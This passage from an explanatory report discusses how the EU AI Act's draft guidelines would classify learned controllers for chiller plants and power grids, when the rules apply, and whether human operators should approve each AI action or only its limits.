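| Controller that shuts down equipment in a dangerous state at a designated grid company | High-risk | It prevents or limits physical damage |
| Topology controller that relieves overloaded lines at a designated grid company | Unclear | It may protect the lines, but relays do so as well |

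A pure energy optimizer therefore appears to fall outside the category, though some of the Commission's examples make this less certain. The draft excludes road-traffic software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything. It includes a control system that gives some road users priority, even though a key advantage of that system is better traffic flow, because a malfunction could cause collisions or block ambulances. Like that system, a learned controller that writes its own setpoints acts directly on equipment. A regulator following this example would consider what a malfunction could do, whatever the controller's stated purpose.

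For a chiller plant with working interlocks, a malfunction would usually mean a warm building and wasted energy, so the exclusion still looks sound. The exclusion is less certain for a topology controller, which often acts only when a line is close to its limit. This resembles a protective function, and a wrong switching action could cause a blackout. The Commission says assessors should consider whether an independent backup would prevent the damage, so protective relays support the exclusion. However, relays protect a line by disconnecting it, which can overload neighbouring lines.

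The draft's electricity examples don't settle the question. The draft includes software that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. It excludes software that warns the control room of a coming outage, because the warning is only one of several precautions. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, because the link to any harm is indirect, even though an error could affect grid stability.

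Adding human oversight does not by itself take a controller out of the high-risk class, because the European Commission classifies systems by their intended purpose and treats oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this to be of little use for systems that directly protect infrastructure. The outage example does not fit well with the Commission's position on oversight, because one reason given for excluding the software is that it leaves the response to an operator rather than acting by itself.

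Splitting a product into modules doesn't avoid the classification either. Under the draft, AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose are assessed as one system. An optimizer sold with a learned safety filter could therefore be high-risk if the pipes depend on the filter for protection. Conventional interlocks outside the AI system make a high-risk classification less likely, which gives owners another reason to install the independent checks described earlier.

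The provider defines the system's intended purpose but may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, since customers don't have to disclose their status. A company designated as a critical entity can instead use its purchase contract to require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules.

The classification does not depend on the size of the action space. An alarm system that controls nothing is high-risk, while a controller with 111 controls may not be. A "not high-risk" classification is therefore not evidence that a controller's limits are adequate. A controller that is not high-risk under this classification may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a lift.

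The duties for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set a fixed new date, which will not move again if technical standards are late. The duties for safety components of regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

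High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A slightly wider temperature range would probably not count as a significant change, but making an optimizer responsible for preventing excess pressure might. The versioned record would help an owner show what the design was on the relevant date.

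The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure*, which repeats the examples, still refers to the guidelines as a draft. EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

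### Approving each action or only the limits

"A human in the loop" can mean a person who approves every command, or one who approves the limits and lets the software act within them. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reviewing each command for one minute would take a person almost five hours. Google's operators complained of a similar burden with their advisory system.

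The best argument for approving each action is that people know things the sensors don't measure. An operator may know that a technician is working inside a cooling tower, or that pupils have an exam in a room that is normally empty. If people approve only the limits, somebody has to foresee such situations, and BCOOLER's facility managers found them hard to list in advance. CISA adds that regular involvement keeps operators in practice for emergencies.

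Operators who must approve each of an AI system's recommendations can start approving them out of habit. If a recommendation arrives every five minutes and one in 1,000 is harmful, an operator will see a harmful one about every three and a half days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. An operator who sees one command at a time will also have trouble noticing a faulty sensor or harm that builds up slowly.

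Approving limits instead of individual commands gives people time to think. An engineer can study a range for a day, test it and ask a colleague before software applies it to all 288 decisions. However, a mistake in the limits also affects all 288 decisions, and nobody reviews the individual commands.

Whether to approve the limits or each action depends on how often the controller acts and how much damage one action can do. In a chiller plant, a poor setpoint usually has a small effect and the next command can reverse it, so approving the limits is more practical. A grid-switching controller that acts only when a line is in danger makes few proposals, but one bad action could cut off a city. In the grid simulator described earlier, an operator would have up to ten minutes to consider a moderate overload, so approving each action is realistic there, and it fits NERC's position. Severe overloads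 leave no time for approval, so protective relays have to handle them.

Owners can also combine the two. Suppose the classroom controller may set the supply air anywhere from 13 to 16°C by itself, but needs an operator's approval for the rest of its 12–18°C range. If 2% of its decisions fall outside the narrower range, the operator gets about six requests a day and has time to consider each one. If nobody answers within five minutes, the setpoint stays where it is. CISA similarly suggests that, for AI that actively changes control logic, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should prompt a human to step in. A stricter reader could still object that most commands reach the equipment without a human in the loop, which is what the agencies want owners to limit.

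There is little field evidence on how well human approval works, and the Greek grid study had no human approvers. An owner can measure how many errors a person catches during the advisory trial, when no recommendation reaches the equipment. If the test team hides 20 harmful recommendations among the real ones and the operators reject only 12, the other eight would have reached the equipment under a rule that operators approve each action.
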